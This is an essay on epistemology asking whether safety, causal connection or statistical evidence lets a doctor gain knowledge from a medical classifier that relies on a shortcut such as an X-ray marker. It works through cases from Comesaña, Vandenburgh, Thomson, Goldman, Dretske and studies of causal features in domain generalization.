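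Juan Comesaña's 2005 Halloween party example is meant to show that safety isn't required for knowledge either. Andy is giving a party at his house, which is down the left road, and Judy stands at a crossroads directing guests there. Andy wants to avoid Michael, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. One guest almost comes disguised as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him that the party is down the left road, and it is. He seems to know where the party is, because someone who knew told him. Yet he could easily have come in disguise, heard the same words, and been wrong.

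*Safety*, a chapter of the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, defends the condition by arguing that worlds in which the guest wears the disguise are no longer close by the time he reaches Judy, because he has already decided against it for reasons of his own. If he had decided by tossing a coin, those worlds would still be close, but then it is less obvious that he knows. This is a reasonable reply to the original case, although it makes the verdict depend on details that Comesaña left out.

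It is less effective against a case by Christoph Kelp, in which a demon wants Russell to believe that it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs and looks at the hall clock. The demon will interfere only if Russell doesn't come down at 8:22 of his own accord. He does, so the demon does nothing, and the clock is working. Russell seems to know the time, although he would have had a false belief if he had come down a little earlier. Mortini explains that if safety is strict enough to deny knowledge to the driver among the fake barns, it also denies knowledge to Russell.

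Philosophers still disagree about whether knowledge requires safety. Mortini keeps a version of the requirement, revised using a theory of functions from the philosophy of biology. Zhao (2025), in *Safety and Future Dependence*, notes that most objections rely on intuitions about knowledge that a defender of safety could easily deny, and offers an objection designed to avoid that weakness.

### Causal safety

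Vandenburgh responds to these problems by asking what could go wrong in the causal relationship between the fact and the evidence, rather than which worlds are similar to ours. We can ignore a possible error of this kind only if it is unlikely and hasn't happened.

In his main example, someone believes that there is a sheep in a field because they see what looks like one. Let S = 1 if there is a sheep, and A = 1 if there appears to be one. Two errors are possible. U = 1 if something other than a sheep, such as a rock, produces the appearance. V = 1 if something stops a real sheep from producing it, perhaps by hiding the sheep. (Vandenburgh uses different letters.) Then:

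A = (S and not V) or U

In words, there appears to be a sheep if there is one and nothing hides it, or if something else looks like one. Each combination of values for S, U and V is an alternative, meaning a way things could be under these causal rules.

The definition also needs a probability cutoff, π, below which an error counts as unlikely. An alternative is causally relevant if every error in it either has a probability above π, given the evidence, or actually occurred. A belief in a proposition p, based on evidence E, is causally safe if p is true in every causally relevant alternative in which E is true.

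Suppose rocks and the like rarely pass for sheep in this area, so both errors are unlikely.

| Actual situation | S | U | V | Belief that there is a sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person sees a sheep | 1 | 0 | 0 | True and causally safe |
| The person sees a rock in an empty field | 0 | 1 | 0 | False |
| The person sees a rock, and a sheep is out of sight | 1 | 1 | 1 | True but not causally safe |

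In the first situation, neither error has occurred, so we can ignore every alternative that contains one. In the remaining alternatives, the appearance came from a sheep, so the belief is causally safe. In the third situation, a rock produced the appearance. Since that error has occurred, we can't ignore alternatives that contain it, and the second situation, where the belief is false, becomes relevant. This is so whether or not the hidden sheep could easily have wandered off.

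If the person sees only a greyish blob in the distance, there is a high probability that something other than a sheep produced it, so the belief isn't causally safe even if the blob is a sheep. Vandenburgh treats the fake barns the same way, because a large proportion of the things that look like barns in that area are fakes. Here he departs from Goldman's earlier causal theory of knowledge, which required only that the fact be causally connected to the belief.

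Causal safety gives the right result for the broken thermometer. The thermometer's reading comes from a fault and not from the temperature, so an error has occurred, and possible cases with a different temperature are relevant even if the angel would never allow them.

Vandenburgh's version of the party story is slightly different but has the same structure. Andy's plan causes both Judy's directions and the party's actual location. Judy could misreport the plan, or Andy could move the party, but neither has happened. Vandenburgh measures the probability of such errors by how often they happen, and people seldom move parties after giving out directions. One party that was nearly moved hardly changes that frequency, so the guest's belief is causally safe. But this depends on counting parties in general. If we counted only parties whose hosts have a plan to avoid someone, the probability would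 be higher, so we again face the problem of choosing which cases to count.

### Causal safety in the clinic

Judy's directions match the party's location because the two have a common cause, not because either causes the other. A shortcut such as a marker on an X-ray could correlate with an illness for the same reason.

We can change the clinic example but keep its original numbers. Suppose there is an outbreak at a care home. Its residents arrive together, and the staff X-ray them in the separate room, where the machine prints the marker. Living at the home both exposed them to the disease and led to the marker on their images. The classifier still outputs "ill" for the 230 patients with the marker, 40 of whom are healthy.

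An "ill" output can be wrong in two ways. A patient may have the marker without coming from the home, perhaps because the other rooms were full. Or a patient may come from the home but not be ill. Suppose each wrong output involves exactly one of these errors and the correct outputs involve neither. Whether a correct output could easily have been wrong then depends on how many of the 40 mistakes are of each kind.

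| Marker, but not from the home | From the home, but not ill | Cutoff of 5% | Cutoff of 10% | Cutoff of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (17.4%) | 0 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| 30 (13.0%) | 10 (4.3%) | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| 20 (8.7%) | 20 (8.7%) | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |

With a cutoff of 10%, a correct output is causally safe when the mistakes divide equally but not when 30 of them are the same error. The doctor is wrong equally often in both cases, but the results differ because Vandenburgh applies the cutoff to each error separately. He accepts this consequence in another example, where 50 people say they will come to a party and each has a 10% chance of not coming. If 10% is low enough to ignore, the belief that all 50 will come can be causally safe, although the probability that they all will is only about 0.5%.

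That is hard to accept for a medical test. A doctor who learned that 17% of "ill" outputs were wrong would hardly be reassured that the mistakes had two causes. A cutoff of 5% would avoid the problem in this example, but not if the mistakes had eight causes that accounted for five patients each, because each error would then have a probability of only 2.2%. Vandenburgh doesn't say what the cutoff is or whether it varies with the context.

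If only one in 200 "ill" outputs were wrong, the total would be 0.5%, and the 199 correct outputs would be causally safe with any of these cutoffs. So Vandenburgh's own criterion doesn't always rule out knowledge from a shortcut. It would still rule out knowing that a patient from elsewhere was ill if that patient was in the separate room only because the others were full, since an error has occurred in that case, however rare such errors are.

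The verdict also depends on what we include in the causal model. Vandenburgh considers a thermometer secretly controlled by someone who measures the temperature another way and sets the display to match. If that person belongs in the model, a belief based on the display may be causally safe by chance. Vandenburgh replies that the model could describe how thermometers work in general, and then the interference would count as an error. We have the same choice with the marker, because it is linked to illness through the care home in this clinic, but a marker in the corner has nothing to do with illness in X-ray departments generally.

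If the marker has no causal link to illness in deployment, no cutoff will make the doctor's belief causally safe. Suppose the staff send patients to whichever room is free, but the clinic now accepts only patients from a specialist, and 199 in 200 of them are ill. An "ill" output will be right 99.5% of the time, as in the outbreak with a single mistake. But the marker now depends only on the room, which has no connection to the patient's health. The possibility that the patient is healthy isn't an error in a causal relationship, so we can't ignore it for being improbable. The doctor has learned only that nearly everyone at this clinic is ill, like someone who blames the Blue Bus Company for a crash because it runs most of the buses in town.

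## Statistical evidence and the demand for a causal connection

The Blue Bus case began with a real lawsuit, which Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* In February 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced a driver to swerve into a parked car and did not stop. The driver hadn't seen the bus clearly, so she sued the only company that ran a regular route along that street. The courts ruled against her, although a civil claim should succeed if it is more likely true than false.

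In the philosophers' version, the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the buses in a city, and a bus that nobody identified has caused a crash. The company is probably responsible, but we can't know that from the 80% figure. If a witness says the bus was blue, it seems we can know this from her testimony, even if such witnesses are right only 80% of the time.

Vandenburgh discusses a similar case from the philosopher Lara Buchak. In it, someone steals your phone while only Jake and Barbara are in the room. Suppose men commit nine in ten phone thefts, and Jake did take the phone. If that statistic is your only evidence, you still don't know that he took it, because for all you know Barbara did.

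These cases suggest an argument about classifiers:

1. An output based on a shortcut is merely statistical evidence about the patient.
2. Merely statistical evidence can't give anyone knowledge about an individual case.
3. So an output based on a shortcut can't give the doctor knowledge that this patient is ill.

Vandenburgh claims only that the comparison fits some classifiers, such as those that are accurate because the disease is rare. The general argument is worth testing because it would apply even to a shortcut that almost never causes a mistake.

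### Is the output merely statistical?

Merely statistical evidence is evidence about how common something is in a group, used to settle a question about one member. In a sense, every classifier relies on such evidence. A classifier that examines the lungs learned to do so because cloudy patches were more common among the infected patients in its training images. If learning from frequencies made an output merely statistical, no classifier could give its users knowledge, and it wouldn't matter whether it used a shortcut.

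We would also have to reject most witnesses. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, imagine a witness who is right about 70% of the time, so that about thirty of every hundred buses she identifies as Blue Bus buses in similar conditions belong to other companies. We could therefore describe her evidence as showing that this bus belongs to a group of which 70% are Blue Bus buses. A 70% market share shows the same thing, so the difference between the two kinds of evidence can't lie in the numbers.

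Some statistics do bear on an individual case. Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) describes a man who says an organisation refused him a job because of his race. His evidence is that the racial mix of its workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the refusal, so Thomson counts the figures as evidence about the man's own case.

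A classifier that uses a shortcut also responds to the individual image. In the original version of the invented clinic, the classifier outputs "ill" for 230 patients and "healthy" for 770, depending on whether each patient's image has the marker. The Blue Bus Company's share of the buses, by contrast, would have been the same whichever bus had crashed.

So the output is merely statistical when the staff assign rooms at random and nearly everyone at the clinic is ill, but this isn't true of every shortcut.

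Shortcuts that do help predict the disease are more like the stolen phone. DeGrave's example was a classifier that infers Covid because a patient looks elderly. It examines the patient, as you might look at Jake, but only to learn which group the patient belongs to. A critic could reply that a classifier that uses the lungs also only puts the patient in a group, people with cloudy lungs. The natural answer is that the disease clouded this patient's lungs but did not make the patient old. That answer relies on causation rather than on a contrast between statistics and other evidence.

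### Lotteries, DNA and motive

Lotteries are the best support for the claim that merely statistical evidence can't give knowledge about an individual case. In an example from Thomson, Bert holds five of a lottery's hundred tickets, and his friend concludes that Bert will lose. Bert does lose, but the friend didn't know he would, and wouldn't have known however many tickets there were.

Enoch and colleagues compare two cases in which you believe that your lottery ticket has lost. In one, the ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning and you have heard nothing about the draw. In the other, it had a one-in-a-thousand chance, but you have read the winning numbers in a newspaper and yours aren't there. Newspapers occasionally misprint numbers, and we can suppose that your chance of having won is again one in a million. Most people would say that you know you have lost only if you have read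 the newspaper. If they are right, a true belief doesn't become knowledge just by being probable enough.

DNA evidence isn't merely statistical, so it isn't a counterexample to the demand for a causal connection, even though experts present it as a frequency and courts take it very seriously. Suppose that the blood at a crime scene has a DNA profile that one person in ten million shares, and a suspect has that profile. If the suspect left the blood, that explains the match, whereas if someone else had left it, the laboratory would almost certainly have found a different profile. The frequency measures how often such a match would mislead, much as an error rate does for a witness. But in a country of 60 million people, about six would have the profile, so the match alone wouldn't show which of them left the blood.

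Evidence of motive is harder to classify. *Against Causal Conditions* (Picinali and Ross, 2025) gives an example in which someone murders a wealthy elderly person by throwing them out of a window. Alfred, who had just married the victim, is the sole heir and has large gambling debts. He has spent fifteen years in prison for murdering another wealthy elderly person in the same way, also just after marrying them. If nothing points to his innocence, it seems reasonable to believe that Alfred did it. Yet all this evidence existed before the murder, and part of its force comes from how people with such a history tend to behave.

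A defender of the argument could reply that the belief is reasonable but isn't knowledge, or that a motive isn't merely statistical evidence because it may have caused the murder. The second reply seems better, but it again makes the answer depend on causation.

### Three accounts of what is missing

Thomson proposes that the missing ingredient is an appropriate causal connection between the evidence and the fact. In her version of the bus case, a cab has caused an accident, and Red Cab runs six in ten of the cabs in town. She gives three examples of evidence that would be about this particular accident:

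- A witness says that the cab looked red. Its being red would explain why it looked that way.
- Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, which became a drunken brawl. The party would explain why one of its cabs caused the accident.
- Shortly afterwards, a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on, and its driver seemed drunk. His drunkenness would explain both crashes.

Thomson thinks this connection matters because knowledge requires a reason that guarantees the truth of the belief. A 95% chance that Bert will lose does not guarantee that he will. But suppose the organisers draw the winner from the ticket stubs, and someone knows that the seller tore up Bertha's only stub. The torn stub is that person's reason for thinking Bertha will lose, and it also causes her to lose.

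Enoch and colleagues appeal to sensitivity: a belief is sensitive if you wouldn't have held it had it been false. If your lottery ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, and you wouldn't have believed that you had lost. The odds would have been the same, so a belief based on them alone wouldn't have changed. Enoch and colleagues don't claim that all knowledge must be sensitive, only that something close to sensitivity is important. They also think that the law should base its suspicion of statistical evidence on incentives and shouldn't care about knowledge for its own sake. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend the account against Michael Pardo, who argues that safety is the property that matters in court.

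Smith relies on what is normal, which he distinguishes from what is frequent. In his main example, a hundred people, including Joe, carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of the hundred has paid. Smith holds that convicting Joe on this evidence would be unjust, and that even privately believing he is a thief would wrong him. A witness who saw Joe steal a television could justify the belief, even if her testimony made his guilt less than 99% probable.

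Smith calls what the witness provides normic support. Evidence gives a belief normic support if, given that evidence, it would be less normal for the belief to be false than true, and its falsity would need more explanation. If the witness is wrong about Joe, something must explain that, such as a lie or a hallucination. If the evidence is only statistical and Joe is the person who paid, that needs no special explanation, since somebody paid.

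For typical ill patients whose images have the clinic's marker, the table shows whether the marker gives the doctor the kind of evidence that each of the three accounts requires.

| Why the marker is on the image | Thomson | Enoch and colleagues | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient looked unwell, as healthy people sometimes do | Yes | Yes | No |
| The patient had symptoms that healthy people almost never have | Yes | Yes | Yes |
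| The patient came from a care home with an outbreak | Yes | No | No |
| The staff chose the room at random | No | No | No |

In the first row, the patient's illness explains the marker, and without the illness the patient would probably have looked well. But a healthy person who looks tired is not very abnormal, so the output lacks normic support. In the care home, living there explains both the infection and the marker, which satisfies Thomson's demand for a causal connection. But a resident who had escaped infection would still have had the marker, so the belief isn't sensitive. It also lacks normic support, because in most outbreaks some residents escape infection.

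None of the accounts rejects an output just because it came from a shortcut. Thomson's is the most permissive here, but it also limits what the marker can show. In Thomson's example, a driver could see that a cab had caused her accident but couldn't see its colour. What she saw is individual evidence that the vehicle was a cab, but not that the cab was red, because a cab's colour has nothing to do with its looking like a cab. Similarly, if flu makes people look just as unwell as Covid does, the marker is individual evidence that the patient is ill, but not that the illness is Covid.

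### Goldman's causal theory

Twelve years before the paper on reliability, Goldman (1967) offered a different reply to Gettier in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*. He argued that a person knows an empirical fact only if the fact and the belief are causally connected in an appropriate way. Someone who sees solidified lava across the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain once erupted can know this, because the eruption left the lava. But suppose someone removed all the lava and, a century later, another person who had never heard of the eruption put new lava there as a hoax. A visitor who drew the same conclusion would be right, but wouldn't know that the mountain had erupted.

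Goldman allows that you may know a fact that didn't cause your belief. Suppose a friend tells you on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, and he goes. Monday's trip can't have caused Sunday's belief, but his intention caused both, so you may have known that he would go. If he had changed his mind and kidnappers had forced him to go downtown anyway, your belief would still have been true, but you wouldn't have known, because his intention wouldn't have caused the trip.

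Since the theory allows common causes, a shortcut can provide the right sort of connection. The care home connects the infection with the marker, just as the intention connected the trip with the belief. In the original clinic, the connection is more direct, because the illness itself led to the marker. The theory does exclude the case of an infected patient who got the marker only because the other rooms were full, since that marker is like the hoaxer's lava.

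Goldman adds a requirement that is harder for the doctor to meet. When knowledge depends on inference, the person must have correctly worked out the important links in the causal chain. Suppose a reporter sees an event and reports it, but a misprint inserts a "not" that reverses the meaning of the report. A reader overlooks the "not" and believes the event happened. The event did cause the reader's belief, but the reader is wrong about how, and so doesn't know that it happened.

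A doctor who thinks the clinic's classifier examines the lungs is also wrong about how the illness led to the output. Goldman admits it is hard to say in general which links are important, but this one surely is. His theory therefore denies the doctor knowledge because the doctor has misunderstood the classifier, not because the marker lacks a causal connection with the illness. A doctor who knew what the marker meant could meet Goldman's requirement with the same output, if the marker was strong enough evidence.

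### Five causal conditions

Picinali and Ross doubt that any causal condition can explain what is wrong with statistical evidence. They try five versions of such a condition, with each later version meant to fix a problem with an earlier one. They mainly discuss when a belief is rational, but they think their result casts doubt on causal conditions for knowledge too.

**But-for Cause** requires evidence that would not exist if the event had not happened. A false belief could then never be rational, however misleading the evidence. We also couldn't tell whether a witness's evidence was good enough until we knew she was right. Picinali and Ross accept that the condition may suit knowledge better, since knowledge requires truth anyway, but they say their later counterexamples apply there too.

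Under **Hypothetical Cause**, evidence justifies believing that an event happened only if the event, supposing it did happen, would be the most plausible causal explanation of the evidence. The event need not have actually happened, so a rational belief can be mistaken. We can therefore believe a witness who says that the bus was green, since its being green would best explain her saying so, but we can't rely on the bus company's market share, which the crash didn't cause. But suppose that the Blue Bus Company runs every bus in the country. The crash didn't cause that fact either, yet it would be absurd to deny that we can believe that the company's bus was responsible.

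**Hypothetical Cause\*** avoids this example by applying only to inferences in which the evidence doesn't logically guarantee the conclusion. It fails in the case of Alfred, because a murder can't cause the murderer's earlier debts and convictions. It would also rule out all beliefs about the future based on such inferences, since we always have the evidence before the event.

Like Goldman's and Thomson's conditions, **Causal Connection** is met by any plausible causal connection between the evidence and the event, including a common cause. Alfred's motive now counts because it may have led to the murder. Picinali and Ross test this version with a jewel theft. Only Lynn, Jerry and Ben could have entered the room, but Lynn was on the other side of the world and Jerry was in a coma. It seems reasonable to conclude that Ben took the jewel, although the others' alibis have no obvious causal connection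 with anything he did. The condition passes this test because Ben's knowledge of the jewel plausibly led him to steal it.

But the condition is so weak that almost any belief meets it. Someone might see a comet and conclude that they have won the lottery. The comet and the lottery result have a common cause if we go back to the beginning of the universe.

**Proximate Causal Connection** therefore requires the connection to be reasonably close. None of the examples refutes this version, but it allows the belief in the Blue Bus case, a belief that causal conditions were supposed to rule out. The company's purchase of its buses is a fairly close cause of its 80% share, and none of those buses could have crashed without it. Picinali and Ross find it surprising that Thomson said the known facts in her cab case didn't even suggest a common cause.

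They get the same result for another well-known example, in which 1,000 people are in the seats at a rodeo and only 499 of them paid. The decision to hold the rodeo is a cause of both the figures and any gatecrashing, so the condition doesn't explain why we shouldn't conclude that a particular spectator gatecrashed.

All this makes it hard to argue that a shortcut prevents knowledge because it is "causally disconnected" from the target. If a connection requires the target to cause the feature, the marker in the original clinic is connected, because the patients' illness led to it. This requirement would also rule out knowledge of the future. If a nearby common cause is enough, even the marker in randomly assigned rooms may be connected, although it gives the doctor no information about who is ill. Illness led the specialist to refer the patient to the clinic, and without the referral there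 would have been no image for the marker to appear on.

Refining the demand for a causal connection is a better response to the Blue Bus result than abandoning that demand. The company's purchase of its buses explains how one of them could have been in the crash, but not why the bus was theirs rather than a competitor's, since the competitors had bought buses too. In Thomson's example, Red Cab's drunken party would help explain why the cab was one of theirs. The party and the purchase differ in what they explain, not in how close they are to the accident. Picinali and Ross's argument doesn't rule out a causal condition based on that difference.

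### Believing something because it is true

According to explanationism, to know something is to believe it because it is true, so the fact must help to explain the belief. Picinali and Ross cite a recent defence of this view by Bogardus and Perrin, and describe a causal condition as one plausible way to spell it out. An explanationist can answer their objection by saying that a causal connection isn't enough unless it explains the belief.

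This gives the right result for Blue Bus. Someone who relies on the company's market share would have believed that it was responsible whichever bus had crashed, so the fact that it was responsible doesn't explain the belief. In the clinic with randomly assigned rooms, the patient's illness explains why there is an X-ray, but not why the classifier's output was "ill". The illness therefore doesn't explain why the doctor believes that the patient is ill.

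But in the original clinic, the illness does explain the output, because it led to the marker. Explanationism therefore does not support the view that every shortcut prevents knowledge. Someone who holds that view would have to add that the explanation must go through the patient's lungs, and it is hard to see why knowledge should require this. A nurse who sees that a patient is grey and struggling to breathe can know that the patient is ill without looking at an X-ray.

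Explanationists also have trouble with common causes. Your friend's trip on Monday doesn't explain why you believed on Sunday that he would go. They could follow Goldman and accept a shared explanation of the belief and the trip, such as your friend's intention, which explains why he went downtown instead of staying home. The care home is a less clear case. Living there helps explain why a resident was exposed to the disease, but not why this one caught it when 40 others with the marker stayed healthy.

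### The stolen phone again

Vandenburgh's causal safety can avoid the Blue Bus result because it lets us ignore only unlikely causal errors that didn't happen. We can add the company's purchase of buses to the causal model, but the model still leaves open which company's bus crashed. If another company were responsible, that wouldn't be a causal error, so we can't ignore the possibility. Vandenburgh treats lotteries the same way. The winning number doesn't depend on anything the ticket holder has evidence about, so we can't ignore the possibility that the ticket won, however small its chance.

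The stolen phone case is harder because Vandenburgh accepts that being a man plausibly has some causal influence on theft. In his simplified model, being a man can lead to personal and social factors that can lead to theft. But in both men and women, those factors often have other sources, such as poverty or family problems. He counts this as a causal error too common to ignore. The possibility that a woman with such problems took the phone is therefore relevant, and your belief that Jake took it isn't causally safe. Vandenburgh concludes that being a man is strong statistical evidence of theft but weak causal evidence.

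Suppose, for illustration, that men commit 90 of every 100 phone thefts, and that in 60 of those 90 the factors had a source other than being a man. The same must be true of the ten thefts by women, so the error occurs in 70% of thefts. If instead women commit only one theft in 1,000, and 600 of the 999 thefts by men had such a source, the belief that a man did it would be false only once in 1,000 times. The error would still occur in about 60% of thefts, so the belief wouldn't be causally safe. The criterion can therefore rule out knowledge even when false beliefs are very rare, as an account of statistical evidence should.

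However, the verdict depends on facts about the causes of crime. If being a man were the only source of the factors in all 90 thefts by men, the error would occur only in the ten thefts by women. With a cutoff of 15%, we could ignore it, and your belief that Jake took the phone could be causally safe. Yet people who deny that you know this don't wait for research on why men steal, and they would probably still deny it if the research showed that being a man was the main cause. Vandenburgh may be right that you don't know Jake took it, but the weak influence of gender on theft doesn't seem to be the whole reason.

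His treatment of the case suggests how to assess a classifier that infers Covid because a patient looks elderly. Old age may make the disease more likely, but the output provides no evidence about whether this patient has been exposed to the virus. The marker in the original clinic may be no more accurate, but it is there because of how the illness affected the patient.

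## When a shortcut can still support knowledge

Low air pressure causes both a barometer's fall and the storm that follows. Someone who sees the needle fall can learn that a storm is coming, even though the needle doesn't cause it. If people can gain knowledge this way, a marker on an X-ray might give a doctor knowledge too. Goldman's causal theory already allowed for common causes, but left open how strong and how lasting the correlation has to be.

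### What makes a correlation good enough

*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) bases an account of knowledge on a theory of information. In this account, the content of a signal is the condition at its source on which the signal's properties depend "in some lawful way". As Jaeger (2004) summarises it, you know that something has a property if and only if you believe that it does and the information that it does caused or sustains your belief. The needle depends on air pressure by physical law, so its fall carries the information that the pressure has dropped. When the clinic's staff assign rooms at random, the marker doesn't depend on anyone's health, so it carries no information about who is ill.

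Dretske also requires the probability of the condition, given the signal, to be 1. If the threshold were, say, 0.9, a signal could carry two pieces of information separately but not together. If each had a probability of 0.91 and they were independent, the probability of both would be about 0.83.

Requiring a probability of 1 is very demanding. Patrick Suppes objects in *Probability and information* (1983) that some errors will persist whatever we do to eliminate them. Storms don't always follow a drop in pressure, so on a strict reading a barometer can give us knowledge of the pressure but never of the storm. Even if 199 of the clinic's 200 patients with the marker are ill, the probability that a patient with the marker is ill is only 0.995.

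Dretske's account lets us set aside some possibilities of error. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) identifies channel conditions and relevant alternatives as two of its central notions. Channel conditions are background conditions that we can treat as fixed, such as the barometer being in working order. Relevant alternatives are the possibilities that the signal has to rule out. If a broken barometer isn't a relevant alternative, it doesn't lower the probability. But one of the clinic's own healthy patients got the marker, and a possibility that has already occurred there is hard to dismiss.

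The philosopher Ruth Millikan sets a weaker requirement. On her account of local natural signs, a correlation has to persist for a reason, but it can have exceptions and need only hold within a limited region. Footprints of a certain shape can be a sign of quail in one wood even if pheasants leave the same prints in the next. An animal can use the sign without knowing why it works, as long as it stays in the wood where the correlation holds.

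By this standard, the marker is a local sign of illness while the staff send patients who look unwell to the separate room. It stops being one on the day they start assigning rooms differently, and the doctor could not tell from the images that this had happened. The barometer is more dependable because physics is the same everywhere. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) describes shortcut learning in machine learning as "not inherently problematic", since a correlation due to a common cause can be very stable if both causal links are natural phenomena that don't vary between settings.

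A local sign may also be a sign of the wrong thing. In the pneumonia study by Zech and others, as Bell and Wang recount, the classifier detected a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position showed which hospital the patient had attended. That could help predict how common pneumonia was among the hospital's patients, but it wasn't evidence of what was happening in the individual patient's lungs.

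### Do causal features work better in new places?

Many researchers expect causal relationships to hold in new settings more reliably than other correlations do. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, using tables of data about people. For each task, they trained models on some groups or settings and tested them on others.

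They also sorted the features by their causal relation to the target. In the diabetes task, four of the 25 features were clearly causes, including education and past smoking. Another 13 were arguably causes, such as obesity, which diabetes can also affect. Six were effects, including high blood pressure, heart disease and having health insurance, which the cost of treatment encourages people to get.

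Models that could use every feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both familiar and new settings, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new setting than models restricted to clear causes. The restricted models lost less in only one task, about deaths in hospital, where they just predicted the more common outcome. Using effects of the target alongside its causes improved accuracy in new settings in all five tasks that included such features. Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for these results and another 460,000 to check them, partly in case they had misclassified a feature.

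The result supports shortcuts less than it appears to. "Causal" here means that the feature is a cause of the target. A cloudy lung is an effect of Covid, so a Covid classifier restricted to causes would have to ignore the lungs. Some of the features that the restricted models lacked were like the cloudy patch, while others, such as health insurance, were more like the chest drain. The restricted models also had little useful information, since in seven tasks they did hardly more than predict the most common outcome.

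In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the datasets with the largest differences. Many of the supposedly causal features, such as place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relationship with the target changed most between settings. For many of the other features, that relationship hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some features or that unmeasured factors had interfered, so the conditions under which causal features should do better didn't hold. In their own simulation, the model with all the features did better when the non-causal relationships stayed the same, and the model with only the causal features did better when those relationships reversed.

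*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to hidden common causes that vary from place to place. A state's economic policies, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. A non-causal feature can stand in for an unrecorded cause, as a barometer reading can stand in for air pressure. The table gives the paper's average results for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

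| Features available | Accuracy in familiar settings | Accuracy in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Clear causes | 81.24% | 69.92% |
| Clear and arguable causes | 84.84% | 76.72% |
| All features | 85.22% | 77.00% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the arguable causes. The remaining features raised accuracy in new settings by only 0.28 percentage points, and slightly lowered it for a simple neural network.

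None of these datasets contained a change as severe as the one in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that simulation, a classifier could use an object's shape, which determined its label, or its colour, which only correlated with the label. When colour matched the label in 98% of training examples but only 2% of test examples, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from nearly 99% to 14%. A classifier restricted to shape stayed near 85%. Someone who could be sure that the relationship between colour and label wouldn't change would have done better with the ordinary classifier.

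### Who needs the causal knowledge?

It can be hard to be sure of that from past cases alone. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that trustworthy AI requires causal assumptions. To make a system accurate, fair, private, explainable and robust in new settings all at once, developers have to distinguish misleading correlations from stable mechanisms, and they generally can't do this from observational data.

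Binkyte and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A model built from a causal diagram did best on fairness, privacy and explainability, but at a hospital not included in training it did worse than a model that used less causal knowledge and learned from several hospitals. They acknowledge that this was a single invented example and that a wrong diagram can do harm. They also say that purely statistical methods may be enough for a developer who has one aim and needs to handle only a limited range of changes.

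Their argument shows that somebody needs causal knowledge to judge whether a correlation will last, but not that the classifier must use only causal features. A sailor may need to know something about weather to trust a barometer in an unfamiliar climate, but the barometer can be reliable without causing storms.

Causal knowledge seems even more important for deciding what to do. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* (Broadbent and Grote, 2022) contrasts reading a barometer to predict a storm with pushing its needle to improve the weather. Similarly, in the clinic, moving a patient to the ordinary room would remove the marker but wouldn't cure the patient. Epidemiologists study disease in populations largely to prevent it, so some want to allow machine learning only as a computing aid within a causal study.

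Broadbent and Grote oppose that restriction. If we define a causal association as one that persists when we intervene, then any model that correctly predicts the results of interventions has found causal associations, however it found them. They answer the objection that nobody is entitled to such a prediction without causal evidence by arguing that a model might be right anyway, and that we already trust many things for their track record without understanding them. They discuss a DeepMind system for predicting kidney injury in hospital patients, which would have prompted doctors to observe the patient in 2.7% of cases but didn't specify what was making those patients ill or what the doctors should do for them.

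They conclude that researchers should proceed with caution. That is a good reason not to ban the research, but users don't yet have knowledge from a model that only might turn out to be right. The doctor with the X-ray has an easier task than the epidemiologist, because she wants to know whether the patient is ill, not what would happen if she intervened. She still has to watch for treatment changing the correlation the model relies on, as it could for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

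### When the classifier uses the lungs and the marker

The Covid classifiers seem to have used the lungs as well as irrelevant features. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) suggests one reason training produces such mixtures. In a simple linear model, a predictor with perfect measurements of the causal features gives no weight to non-causal features that share a common cause with them. If the measurements contain errors, the predictor uses the non-causal features too. Similarly, if the signs of disease are faint or the X-rays are blurred, a marker becomes more useful to the classifier.

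Suppose a new classifier gives each patient's lungs between 0 and 10 points and adds 3 points for the marker. It outputs "ill" if the total is at least 5. Healthy lungs score 0, or at most 3 if they have an old scar.

| Patient | Lungs | Marker | Total | Output | Output without the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, who is ill | 7 | 3 | 10 | Ill | Ill |
| Ben, who is ill | 3 | 3 | 6 | Ill | Healthy |
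| Clare, who is only tired | 3 | 3 | 6 | Ill | Healthy |

Anna's lungs alone would have produced the output. Ben fell ill so recently that his illness doesn't show in his lungs yet, and his 3 points come from an old scar. He has the marker because his illness made him look unwell. Clare also has a scar, and she has the marker because she looked tired.

A reliabilist who assesses the classifier as a whole will treat Anna's and Ben's outputs alike. We could assess outputs that need the marker separately, but then we would have to justify that division, which is the generality problem again. Anna's and Ben's outputs don't differ in sensitivity either. If Ben hadn't been ill, he would probably have looked well, and without the marker his 3 points would have produced the output "healthy".

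Safety does distinguish them. Ben could easily have been tired instead of ill, as Clare was, and the output would still have been "ill". If Anna had been tired instead, her lungs would have been clear, and the marker's 3 points wouldn't have been enough for the output "ill". A strict version of safety might count against the doctor's belief about Anna too, because the same method gives the doctor a false belief about Clare.

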